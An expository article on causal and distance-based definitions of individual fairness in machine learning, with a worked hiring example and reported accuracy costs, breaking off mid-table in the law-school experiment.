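# Causal definitions of individual fairness and their cost in accuracy

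## Similar treatment, causal models and a worked hiring example

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. It is one of several competing standards that researchers apply to machine-learning systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Many of the others compare groups. Demographic parity, for instance, requires that men and women receive favourable predictions at the same rate. Causal versions of individual fairness, which date from about 2017, define similarity through cause and effect, by comparing a person with the same person as they would have been with a different sex or race. Characteristics such as sex and race, which should not improperly influence a decision, are called sensitive attributes and are usually written as A.

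### Similar in what respect?

The survey *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the principle that like cases deserve like treatment with Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave the principle a form that a computer can check. They assumed a numerical distance between each pair of people that measures how alike the two are for the task, and required that people a short distance apart have nearly the same chance of each outcome.

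What the definition requires then depends on the distance. For lending, it might reflect creditworthiness. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They considered justifying any such distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) criticise the definition more sharply in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that it replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair distance.

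The complaint is a good one. Suppose two applicants have the same test score, but one had months of coaching. They differ in the ability they brought to the test, and no amount of data on applicants can settle whether they should be compared by score or by ability.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

An employer that deletes A from the data satisfies what Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call fairness through unawareness, which requires only that a predictor leave A out of its inputs. But other features carry the same information. An address, for example, often reveals race. Dwork and colleagues cite a study of Facebook friendships in which the sexual preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer would have hidden very little.

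Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the leak by training a model on each of several standard datasets to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining features. They scored each model by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for predicting sex on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, and 0.98 for predicting race on Crime, a dataset on violent crime rates. It was lower, at 0.69, for predicting race on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

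In 2018, it emerged that a résumé-ranking model at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club" (*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, 2025). Newer screening tools use large language models, which can pick up subtler cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants for the Singapore job market. The variants had no names but included cues such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped in inferring gender.

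*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test using college affiliations. Some anonymous résumés mentioned a historically Black college, and others a mostly white one. A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not fully explain any bias. But the bias shrank significantly when the experimenters suppressed race-related patterns inside the models, which they had located using separate data.

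One could go further and also delete the features that correlate with the sensitive attribute A. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports that on the Adult dataset, every classifier then performed worse, and the weakly correlated features that remained could still be used to predict the sensitive attribute. Pruning can still help, as Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the most correlated features reduced the harm from biased training labels. But a feature that correlates with A may also matter for the task, so removing it can discard useful information.

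Deleting race from the inputs can even create unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive, so an insurer who prices on car colour alone will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer who uses both race and colour can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and what remains tracks aggressive driving. Whether an input is safe to use therefore depends on what caused the features, which correlations alone do not show.

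### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes how the features came about. It has one equation for each variable, which expresses that variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background term. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, suggest thinking of the model as a computer program that generates people by drawing random numbers (the background terms) and then running the equations in order as assignments. The background terms stand for whatever affects a person from outside the model.

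Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. The descendants of A are the variables that A affects, directly or through other variables. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with a stylised model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In their model, men apply to a science department with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. Science departments admit 80 per cent of applicants and arts departments admit 10 per cent, regardless of sex. As a result, 59 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women are admitted. Admission is a descendant of sex here, through choice of department, even though sex has no direct effect on the decision.

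A graph specifies less than the equations. An arrow allows an effect of any size or shape, including none, so the graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect.

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for a variable A with the value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking only at the people who happen to have that value, as a toy example from Hardt and Recht shows. Half of a population exercises, and none of them become overweight or develop heart disease. Among the other half, a third become overweight and, independently, a third develop heart disease. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore one in six, but the rate among overweight people is one in three, because none of them exercise. Weight predicts heart disease in this population but doesn't cause it, since the equation for heart disease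 contains exercise and not weight. Intervening to make everybody overweight would therefore leave the overall rate at one in six.

### The hiring example

An employer wants to predict how well applicants will do a job, and has their scores on a test. The model is as small as it can usefully be:

- A, the sensitive attribute, is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- U, skill, has mean 0 and variance 1. The employer cannot see it.
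- X = 2A + U is the test score.
- Y = X + E is job performance, where E is noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

A, U and E are independent of one another. The score and job performance are descendants of A, but skill and noise are not. Belonging to the group with A = 1 adds two points to both the test score and job performance, perhaps because this group had better training.

The best predictor of Y given both X and A is the score, X. Its error is E, so its mean squared error is 1. Because A adds nothing once the employer knows the score, an employer who deletes A from the data gets the same predictor as one who keeps it. Predictions still average 2 in one group and 0 in the other. If skill follows a normal distribution, the score alone identifies group membership with an AUC of 0.92, about as well as the other features in Adult identify sex.

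### Computing a counterfactual

Suppose an applicant has A = 1 and X = 3, and we want to know what her score would have been with A = 0. Kusner and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the background terms from what is known about the person. Her score is 3 and group membership accounts for 2 of it, so U = 3 − 2 = 1.
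2. Action: change A by intervention. Replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same background terms. X = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.

Her counterfactual twin is the same person with the same background terms but the other value of A, so the twin has A = 0 and X = 1. With X as the predictor, her score is 3 and her twin's is 1. Her actual performance would have changed by the same two points, because E also stays fixed.

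Another applicant, with A = 0 and a score of 3, is her closest match by score, but his skill is 3 and hers is 1. He and the twin could each count as "the similar person", and counterfactual fairness chooses the twin. The choice matters because the two are very different, so a rule that treats her the same as one can treat her differently from the other.

The evidence does not always determine the background terms exactly, as an example from Hardt and Recht shows. A driver picks one of two routes at random. Traffic is bad everywhere on half of all days, and each route independently has an accident half the time. She took route 1 and sat in traffic, and we want the chance that route 0 would have been clear. With no other information, the chance that a given route is clear is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But her jam rules out the combination of a good day and no accident on route 1. Three equally likely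 combinations remain, only one of them on a good day, so the chance of a good day falls to 1/3 and the answer to 1/6. Without abduction, we would have wrongly answered 1/4. In cases like this one the counterfactual is a probability distribution, and the same would be true of the hiring example if the employer knew only whether each applicant had passed.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Three questions about A are easy to confuse: what happens among people who have A = 0, what would happen if everyone had A = 0, and what would have happened to this applicant had A been 0. In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Wu and Wang (2026) follow Pearl in calling these seeing, doing and imagining. In the hiring example, the average score among applicants with A = 0 is 0, the average under do(A = 0) is also 0, and this applicant's own score would have been 1 had A been 0.

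Pearl's procedure covers all three kinds of question. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that leaving out the action step answers a question about observation, and leaving out abduction answers one about intervention.

Observing A and setting A give the same result in the hiring example only because nothing in the model influences A. Loftus and colleagues give a set of equations in which the results differ. A common cause Z raises both a continuous A and an outcome Y, and A also raises Y. If every coefficient and every variance of a background term is 1, people with A = a have an average outcome of 1.5a, because a high A is also a sign of a high Z. Under do(A = a), A is unrelated to Z, so the average is a.

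Doing and imagining also differ because an average can hide differences between individuals. Wu and Wang describe ten people whose average gain from a treatment is 0.1, although five of them gain 1 and the other five lose 0.8. The same can happen with fairness. Counterfactual parity requires the rate of favourable decisions to be the same whichever value of A everyone has, and Wu and Wang classify it as doing. Requiring the same decision for every person and their twin is imagining, and it needs much stronger assumptions, namely a full causal model and background terms that one can recover from it.

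Suppose that, in the hiring example, X = U still holds for applicants with A = 0, but the true equation for applicants with A = 1 is X = 2 − U. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, the distribution of scores is unchanged, both within each group and under either intervention. But the counterfactual twin of the applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 does change. Abduction now gives U = −1, so her score with A = 0 would have been −1 instead of 1. No amount of test score data, and no experiment that assigned A at random, could distinguish the two models, so anyone who chooses one has to justify it on other grounds.

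### Measuring accuracy and unfairness

Researchers usually measure accuracy for numerical outcomes with root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. RMSE is in the same units as the outcome, and lower is better. The employer's best predictor has an RMSE of 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report AUC, where higher is better.

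One way to measure unfairness is the gap between the predictions for a person and their twin, which is 2 for every applicant under the predictor X. A common measure for comparing whole populations, such as the predictions under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1), is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference, over a family of functions of limited size, between a function's average on one distribution and its average on the other. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions match, as *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) explains.

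There are two ways to put such a number to work. Dwork and colleagues made fairness a hard constraint and minimised the loss among the classifiers that satisfied it. The alternative is to let fairness and accuracy trade against each other, by training the model to minimise

prediction loss + λ × unfairness

where λ, the weight of the fairness penalty, fixes how much unfairness counts against prediction error. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. ε-IFair, ℓ-IFair and C-IFair, methods for a causal graph that is only partly known, have this penalised form (the "IF" in their names is short for interventional fairness, a population-level standard, and not for individual fairness).

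In the hiring example, let the prediction loss be mean squared error and let unfairness be the square of the gap between twins. The best linear predictors that use X and A subtract some amount s from the score of every applicant with A = 1 and add s to everyone else's. This raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1 + s² and narrows the gap from 2 to 2(1 − s). The employer therefore minimises 1 + s² + 4λ(1 − s)², which gives s = 4λ/(1 + 4λ). With λ = 1/4, s is 1/2, so the gap narrows from 2 to 1 and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. The applicant with a score of 3 now gets a prediction of 2.5, and her twin gets 1.5.

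The effect of a given λ depends on the form of the penalty. If the employer penalises the gap itself instead of its square, the same λ of 1/4 gives s = 1/4, which leaves a gap of 1.5 and a mean squared error of about 1.06. Two methods with equal weights may produce quite different levels of fairness, so any comparison has to use the accuracy and unfairness that each one reached.

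## Similarity as distance between features

Dwork and colleagues wrote their requirement as an inequality. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, and for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people and D is a distance between their outcome distributions. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 50 and 70 per cent. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

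The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs. A cut-off gives one applicant no chance of approval and guarantees approval to another who scored one point more. The condition allows this only if the distance between the two applicants is at least 1, so the chance of approval normally has to rise gradually with the score.

Giving everybody the same chance always satisfies the condition but is useless to a lender, so Dwork and colleagues minimised the loss subject to that condition. Standard linear programming can solve this problem. The distance does not determine the lender's aims. For example, two advertisers could use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to target people with good credit and the other to target people with poor credit.

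The best argument for defining similarity as distance between features is that it doesn't require a causal model. People who know the domain state openly which differences matter and by how much. Lenders and universities already make such judgements when they use credit scores or combine grades with test scores.

The condition also rules out abuses that group comparisons miss. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A strong minority candidate whom the firm ignores is close to a strong majority candidate whom it invites, and the condition forbids treating them so differently.

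The condition does not guarantee equal rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups is at most their earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the two groups to match. If the employer in the hiring example measures distance by the difference in test scores, the groups are 2 points apart. The most accurate predictor, the score X itself, satisfies the condition exactly and still favours one group by 2 points on average.

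An employer who thinks this is unfair has to change the distance. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) warns that a distance that draws on the sensitive attribute, even indirectly, can let discrimination through. The test score does that here. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that choosing a better distance is hard, especially with many features. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) still gives this difficulty as the reason why individual fairness is uncommon in practice.

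### The ε–δ version

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use a threshold instead. A model is ε–δ individually fair if any two people within distance ε of each other receive predictions within δ of each other. (The ε in the name ε-IFair limits something else.)

Benítez-Peña and colleagues present the two conditions as equivalent, but they can disagree in both directions. Take ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1:

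| Distance between two people | Gap in their predictions | Lipschitz condition | ε–δ condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | violated | satisfied |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | satisfied | violated |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | violated | does not apply to this pair |

The top row matters most for discrimination. If the distance ignores sex, two people who differ only in sex have distance 0 between them. The Lipschitz condition then requires identical predictions for both, while the ε–δ condition allows their predictions to differ by up to δ.

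The bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because the ε–δ condition allows a large jump only where there is nobody in between. If somebody stands halfway between the two people, 0.125 from each, the condition limits each half of the gap to 0.1 and so the whole gap to 0.2. A model that meets the Lipschitz condition also meets the ε–δ condition whenever δ is at least as large as ε.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) has a compromise, which keeps the Lipschitz condition but adds a small constant slack to the permitted gap.

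### Penalising pairs

The simplest way to train for similar treatment is to penalise differences between the predictions for similar people. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) does this for linear and logistic regression. Its penalty pairs members of one group with members of the other, squares the difference between their predictions, and gives more weight to pairs whose actual outcomes were close. Two people therefore count as similar if their outcomes were similar, whatever their features, as with two defendants who both reoffended. Because the differences are squared before they are added up, favouring one member of a group can't make up for disfavouring another. A group version of the penalty adds up the differences before squaring, which does allow that.

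The price of fairness is a measure for comparing datasets. Let α be the share of the unconstrained model's unfairness that a constrained model may keep. The price at α is the lowest mean squared error that a constrained model can reach, divided by the unconstrained model's error.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has to use a single linear formula based on the test score. Predictions are then wX plus a constant, and the gap between any two applicants' predictions is proportional to w. The penalty squares these gaps, so cutting it to a quarter requires lowering w from 1 to 1/2, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.5. Earlier, when the penalty applied to the gap between twins, cutting the square of that gap to a quarter gave an error of only 1.25, because the employer could use A to shrink the group difference alone. The single formula also shrinks differences in skill.

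The loss in accuracy varied widely across the real datasets. It stayed low on COMPAS and on a dataset of prison sentences, but rose steadily on Crime and on a dataset of law students taking the bar exam. On most of the six datasets, individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. Using separate models for the two groups should in theory reduce the loss, but it barely did on most of the datasets. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends on the domain. They used only linear and logistic regression, which they acknowledge perform poorly on some of these datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a more flexible model would lose.

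### Training along sensitive directions

In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) learned the distance from data. For the Adult income dataset, they first fitted a model that predicts sex from the other features. Its coefficients define a direction, a weighted combination of features, along which men and women tend to differ. Differences along that direction, or in recorded sex or race, add nothing to the distance between two people.

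Their method, SenSR, then trains the model by repeatedly altering the training examples to make its predictions as wrong as possible and updating it to do better on the altered examples. The total distance the examples can move is kept small, but moves along the sensitive directions don't count toward that limit. This is a form of distributionally robust training, which requires a model to perform well on every population close to the training data. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, SenSR compares the prediction for an altered person with the true label, so it rewards both accuracy and consistency.

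The table below shows results on Adult, averaged over ten splits of about 45,000 people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on high earners and on everyone else. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose classification stays the same when "husband" is changed to "wife" or the reverse. The last column gives the same measure for sex and race.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Sex and race consistency |
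|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.3% | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Removing the sensitive directions from the data | 81.3% | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial debiasing (a group method) | 81.2% | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| SenSR | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 |

SenSR reduced accuracy by 2.6 points and balanced accuracy by 4 points, but it also reduced the share of people whose classification depended on "husband" or "wife" from about 15 per cent to 7 per cent. Removing the sensitive directions barely reduced accuracy but left that share at 13 per cent. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gaps between groups but made individual consistency worse.

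The loss of accuracy was smaller in a second experiment, on classifying words as positive or negative. An ordinary classifier scored typically white names well above typically African-American ones. SenSR cut that gap from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy went from 95 to 94 per cent, a difference within the noise. Yurochkin and colleagues had derived the sensitive directions from a long list of baby names. When they instead used the test names themselves, the race gap shrank further, to 0.11, but the gap between a sentence about Italian food and one about Mexican food was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the longer list, which shows that a distance can also overfit.

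The consistency tests change only the recorded attribute. In the hiring example, the predictor X would pass them perfectly because it never uses A, yet its predictions for an applicant and her counterfactual twin differ by 2 points. Benítez-Peña and colleagues call the altered record the person's counterfactual, but a counterfactual twin also differs in whatever A affects.

Learning the sensitive direction from data produces the opposite error. The test score is the only feature that predicts A, so the sensitive direction is the score. The distance between any two applicants is then 0, and only a constant prediction would treat them all alike. The method would discard information about skill along with group advantage, because a feature that predicts A may contain much that A did not cause.

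### Searching for the worst case

SenSR uses gradients to search for bad cases and can miss the worst ones. Benussi and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming instead. They enclosed each neuron's response between piecewise-linear bounds so that a solver could prove an upper limit on the gap between the predictions for any two people within ε of each other. The proof covers every possible combination of features, including those that appear in no dataset. During training, the solver takes each example and finds the person within ε of it whose prediction differs most from the example's, and the loss includes that difference. They trained for accuracy alone during the first half of training and then weighted accuracy and fairness equally.

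They tested this on Adult, Crime and two credit datasets, with ε set to 0.2. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the provable gap was on average 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR. A few gaps very close to zero can inflate such an average, so a single case is easier to interpret. On Adult, the provable gap for a network with 100 neurons was about 58 times smaller than with SenSR (0.0007 against 0.042).

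Such a small gap also limits how much the model's predictions can vary. If each person in a chain is 0.2 from the next, 25 steps cover a distance of 5 but can change the predicted probability by less than 0.02. Since the limit applies to probabilities, two nearly identical people on either side of a 50 per cent cut-off can still get opposite decisions.

The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy rose slightly under both SenSR and the new method, but plain accuracy was clearly highest for networks trained without the sensitive features and with no fairness penalty. Benussi and colleagues suggest that fair training helped with the imbalance between common and rare outcomes. The earlier Adult results fit this explanation, since SenSR lowered balanced accuracy there and Yurochkin and colleagues had trained every model on equal numbers of high and low earners. The apparent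 gain may therefore come from correcting the imbalance, which could be done with less computation. Training the smallest network on Adult took two hours instead of 17 seconds, and the 100-neuron network took nine hours.

Later work has reduced the computation needed. The certified training method in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) runs about four times faster per iteration than an earlier method with guarantees. Both methods consistently kept individual fairness higher than ordinary training did.

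Another idea is to accept lower accuracy only where necessary. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) found that accuracy was consistently lower for people whose predictions were less robust, and proposed using a fairness-constrained model for them and a standard model for everyone else. This remains a proposal. But two similar people on either side of the dividing line would go to different models, which might treat them differently.

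*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) estimates the distance from comparisons among three people at a time, using a standard model of noisy choices. Classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated distance were also fair under the true one. But the paper simulated the comparisons from a known distance, and real judges may not agree on one.

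### One distance, two companies

Plečko and Bareinboim object that the same feature distance can make a fair system look unfair or an unfair one look fair, depending on what caused the data. They imagine two companies scoring job applicants. In both, A is sex, X is the score on an aptitude test, Y is the company's hiring score, and the distance between applicants is the difference in X. An unrecorded age group, H, is 0 or 1 and always equals A, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short.

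- Company 1: X depends on neither sex nor age, and Y = A − H + X + noise.
- Company 2: X = H + P, where P is how much the applicant prepared, and Y = P + noise.

At Company 1, A − H is zero for every applicant, so people with a test score of x get an average hiring score of x. The gap between any two applicants' average hiring scores equals the distance between the applicants, so the company satisfies the Lipschitz condition. But sex directly affects its decisions, since changing A while holding H fixed changes Y by 1.

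At Company 2, preparation is the test score minus H, and H equals A, so the average hiring score is x − a. If two applicants both score 3 on the test, the one with A = 0 gets an average hiring score of 3 and the one with A = 1 gets 2. The distance between their features is 0 but their average hiring scores differ by 1, so the company violates the condition. However, A appears in neither equation, so changing an applicant's A would not change their test score or hiring score.

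In another of their examples, a company hires accountants by test score and also measures distance by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones, but women leave the profession earlier and so tend to be younger when they apply. These two influences are 14 percentage points each in opposite directions, so they cancel. Men and women have the same distribution of scores, the company hires them at the same rate, and it satisfies the condition. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether women leave by choice or because the profession drives them out, and the test scores are the same either way.

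Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that the definition rules out a direct effect of A under two assumptions. The first is that the distance ignores A, so two people who differ only in A are 0 apart and must get the same prediction. The second is causal, and the guarantee needs it: no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and either A or the recorded features.

### Putting causal knowledge into the distance

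A defender can reply that Company 2 used the wrong distance. Dwork and colleagues defined distance between people, and their definition doesn't limit it to the recorded features. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, in many realistic settings the distance will probably not be a simple function of those features. Anyone who knew that one age group gets a free point on the test would compare applicants by preparation, X − H. The two applicants who both scored 3 are then 1 apart, which matches the gap in their hiring scores, so Company 2 satisfies the condition.

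This works less well for Company 1. Neither sex nor age affects its test, so the difference in test scores looks like the right distance. Since A and H coincide in every applicant, comparing actual applicants cannot reveal the effect of sex. An auditor who had the company's formula could find that effect by entering A = 1 and H = 0, a combination that never occurs. The method of Benussi and colleagues would check such cases if age were among the inputs. But changing A while holding H fixed is an intervention, so the auditor is asking a causal question.

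Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distance. If a group has had unequal access to resources, its members' scores may understate their potential, and it may be more appropriate to treat its strongest members as similar to the strongest members of the other group. In the hiring example, the employer could subtract 2 from the score of everyone with A = 1 before comparing applicants. The distance between an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 3 and someone with A = 0 and a score of 1 is then 0, and these second values are those of her counterfactual twin. Under this distance, the predictor X violates the condition. The best predictor that satisfies it is X − 2A + 1, which ranks people by skill alone and has a mean squared error of 2 instead of 1.

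However, the employer makes a causal claim by subtracting 2. The data show that average scores differ by 2 between the groups, but not whether group membership caused the difference or a common cause produced both. An employer who adjusts the distance this way therefore needs a causal model, and some later methods derive the distance directly from one.

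## Counterfactual fairness: the same decision had the person's group been different

Kusner and colleagues avoid having to choose a distance by comparing each person with their counterfactual twin. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if a person and their twins always receive the same distribution of predictions. Formally, this means that

P(Ŷ(U; A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(U; A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

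for all features x, all predictions y, and all values a and a′ of the sensitive attribute. The symbols have these meanings:

- Ŷ is the prediction, as distinct from the true outcome Y.
- U stands for the person's background terms. In the hiring example, the one that matters is skill.
- A ← a is an intervention that sets A to a, so Ŷ(U; A ← a) is the prediction that someone with background terms U would receive if A were a.
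- X = x and A = a, after the bar, are the facts about the actual person, from which we infer U.

Both sides condition on the same facts, shown after the bar. On the left, the intervention sets A to the value it already had, so that side describes the prediction the person actually gets. On the right, the intervention sets A to a′, but the evidence still has A = a because abduction comes before the change to A.

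The predictor X violates the definition because its predictions for each pair of twins differ by 2 points. For the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 3, the left side of the definition gives probability 1 to a prediction of 3, and the right side gives probability 1 to a prediction of 1.

The definition requires only that the two predictions have the same distribution. A lottery that gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of an interview satisfies it, even if a person wins and their twin would have lost. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the two predictions must always match. They preferred the original, partly because it is unclear whether independent randomness of this kind is unfair.

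### The case for an individual standard

Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, a predictor is fair if the protected attribute A does not cause its prediction in any individual case. A weaker standard would require only that predictions have the same distribution across the population whichever value A is set to. Kusner and colleagues object that this standard constrains only the average effect of A, so an employer could discriminate strongly against half of the applicants and strongly in favour of the other half.

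In the hiring example, suppose the employer predicts U + 1 for applicants with A = 0 and 1 − U for applicants with A = 1. If skill U is distributed symmetrically around zero, setting everyone's A to 0 or to 1 gives the same distribution of predictions, so the employer meets the population-level standard. Yet an applicant with a skill of 2 gets a prediction of 3 with A = 0 and −1 with A = 1, and among applicants with A = 1, the more skilled get lower predictions.

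A defender of the weaker standard might object that real effects rarely cancel out like this. Kusner and colleagues answer that this objection is itself a counterfactual claim, since it concerns what would have happened to each individual, and they prefer to state such assumptions openly.

They also separate the prediction Ŷ from the outcome Y so that the standard can correct for past injustice. In one of their examples, a lender wants to know who will default. Some employers are prejudiced, so A affects who has a job and therefore who defaults. A lender that predicted every default correctly would still violate counterfactual fairness, because some borrowers who default would have had a job and repaid the loan if A had been different.

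### Predicting from what A does not affect

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are neither A nor descendants of A. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let W be such a variable. No chain of arrows leads from A to W, so A appears neither in the equation for W nor in the equations for anything that influences W.
2. Both sides of the definition start from the same evidence about the person, so they give the same probabilities to each possible setting of the background terms.
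3. The intervention replaces only the equation for A. For any given setting of the background terms, the remaining equations therefore produce the same W whether A is a or a′.
4. A function of such variables also takes the same value in both cases. Its distribution is therefore the same on both sides, which is what the definition requires.

Background terms qualify too, because nothing in the model influences them. In the hiring example, the employer can't know the noise in job performance in advance but can work out skill, U, from the score and A. Among people with skill U, performance averages U + 2 if A = 1 and U if A = 0. The groups are the same size, so the best prediction from skill alone is U + 1. This is too low or too high by 1, plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 1 for X and 3 for predicting the average for everyone.

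The applicant with a score of 3 and her twin now both get a prediction of 2. Written in terms of the data, U + 1 is X − 2A + 1, the same predictor that came from adjusting the distance between applicants. This formula uses both A and X, a descendant of A. Kusner and colleagues allow this as long as the prediction's overall dependence on A disappears. They warn that this will not happen in general, but here the −2A cancels the 2A in the score.

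An auditor who compares applicants with equal scores would think this predictor discriminates. A man with A = 0 and a score of 3 gets a prediction of 4, while a woman with A = 1 and the same score gets 2. Kusner and colleagues would reply that the auditor is comparing people with different skills, 3 for him and 1 for her. Changing A would not change either person's prediction. But both applicants will perform at 3 on average, so the employer overestimates him by 1 and underestimates her by 1. These errors cause the extra mean squared error.

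The rule about descendants also allows a predictor to use variables that influence A, since these are not descendants of A. A predictor could therefore use the race of an applicant's mother and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues argue that the fault in such cases lies in the choice of sensitive attributes, and that a list that includes race should also include the mother's race.

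### How leaving out race can create unfairness

In Kusner and colleagues' red-car example, race affects the choice of car but not the driving. The linear version is X = αA + βU and Y = γU, where X is the preference for red cars, A is race, U is aggressiveness, Y is the accident rate, and α, β and γ are all nonzero.

Suppose the two races are equally common, U has variance 1, α is 2, and β and γ are 1. Preference for red cars then follows the same equation as the test score in the hiring example, X = 2A + U, but the outcome is U. If the insurer leaves out race, the best linear prediction from X has a slope of 1/2. A driver and their twin differ by 2 in X and so by 1 in predicted accidents, even though A has no effect on accidents. The mean squared error is 1/2.

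If the insurer includes race, ordinary regression gives X − 2A, which equals U. Twins get the same prediction and the error falls to zero, so deleting race would make the predictions both less fair and less accurate. In general, the formula is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU, so the cancellation doesn't depend on the numbers in this example.

Including race in the regression makes the predictions fair only if race has no effect on the outcome. In another example, a city predicts arrests from race and neighbourhood. Race affects where people live because housing is segregated, and neighbourhoods with more police record more arrests. The predictions are then unfair even with race included, because the regression reproduces the effect of race on arrests through neighbourhood. The hiring example is similar, as a regression on both the score and A returns the score. In such cases, the modeller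 has to infer the background terms and restrict the predictor to them.

### The training algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call their procedure FairLearning. It takes a dataset and a causal model, and works as follows:

1. For each person in the data, draw several possible values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with those features and that value of A. When this distribution is hard to calculate, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing random samples from it.
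2. Replace each person's record with several copies, one for each draw.
3. Train an ordinary model to predict Y from the drawn values of U and any recorded features that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and average the model's predictions over its possible values.

In the hiring example, the score and A determine skill exactly, so one draw is enough and the trained model is U + 1. When the data leave U uncertain, the averaging in the last step can bring unfairness back. Suppose skill is normally distributed and the employer learns only whether each applicant scored at least 2. The average skill of applicants with A = 1 who pass is 0.80. The twin of such an applicant would fail 95 per cent of the time, and the average skill of applicants with A = 0 who fail is −0.06. The employer would usually make a lower prediction for the twin, even though the prediction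 uses only inferred skill.

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal assumptions. At the first, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. This requires knowing little more than which features qualify, but often hardly any do. The second level adds hidden variables, such as knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some randomness. The third gives each feature an exact equation with an additive error term, and the predictor uses the estimated errors. Stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the data.

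### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law-school entrance exam (LSAT) score. Kusner and colleagues believed that the sensitive attributes, race and sex, affect all the grades and scores, so a first-level model had no features to use.

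Their second-level model assumes that race, sex and a hidden variable, knowledge (K), influence GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. They estimated knowledge for each student and called the resulting predictor Fair K. For their simpler third-level predictor, Fair Add, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then used what was left over (the residuals) to predict first-year grades.

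They trained on 80 per cent of the students and tested on the rest:

| Predictor | What it uses | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
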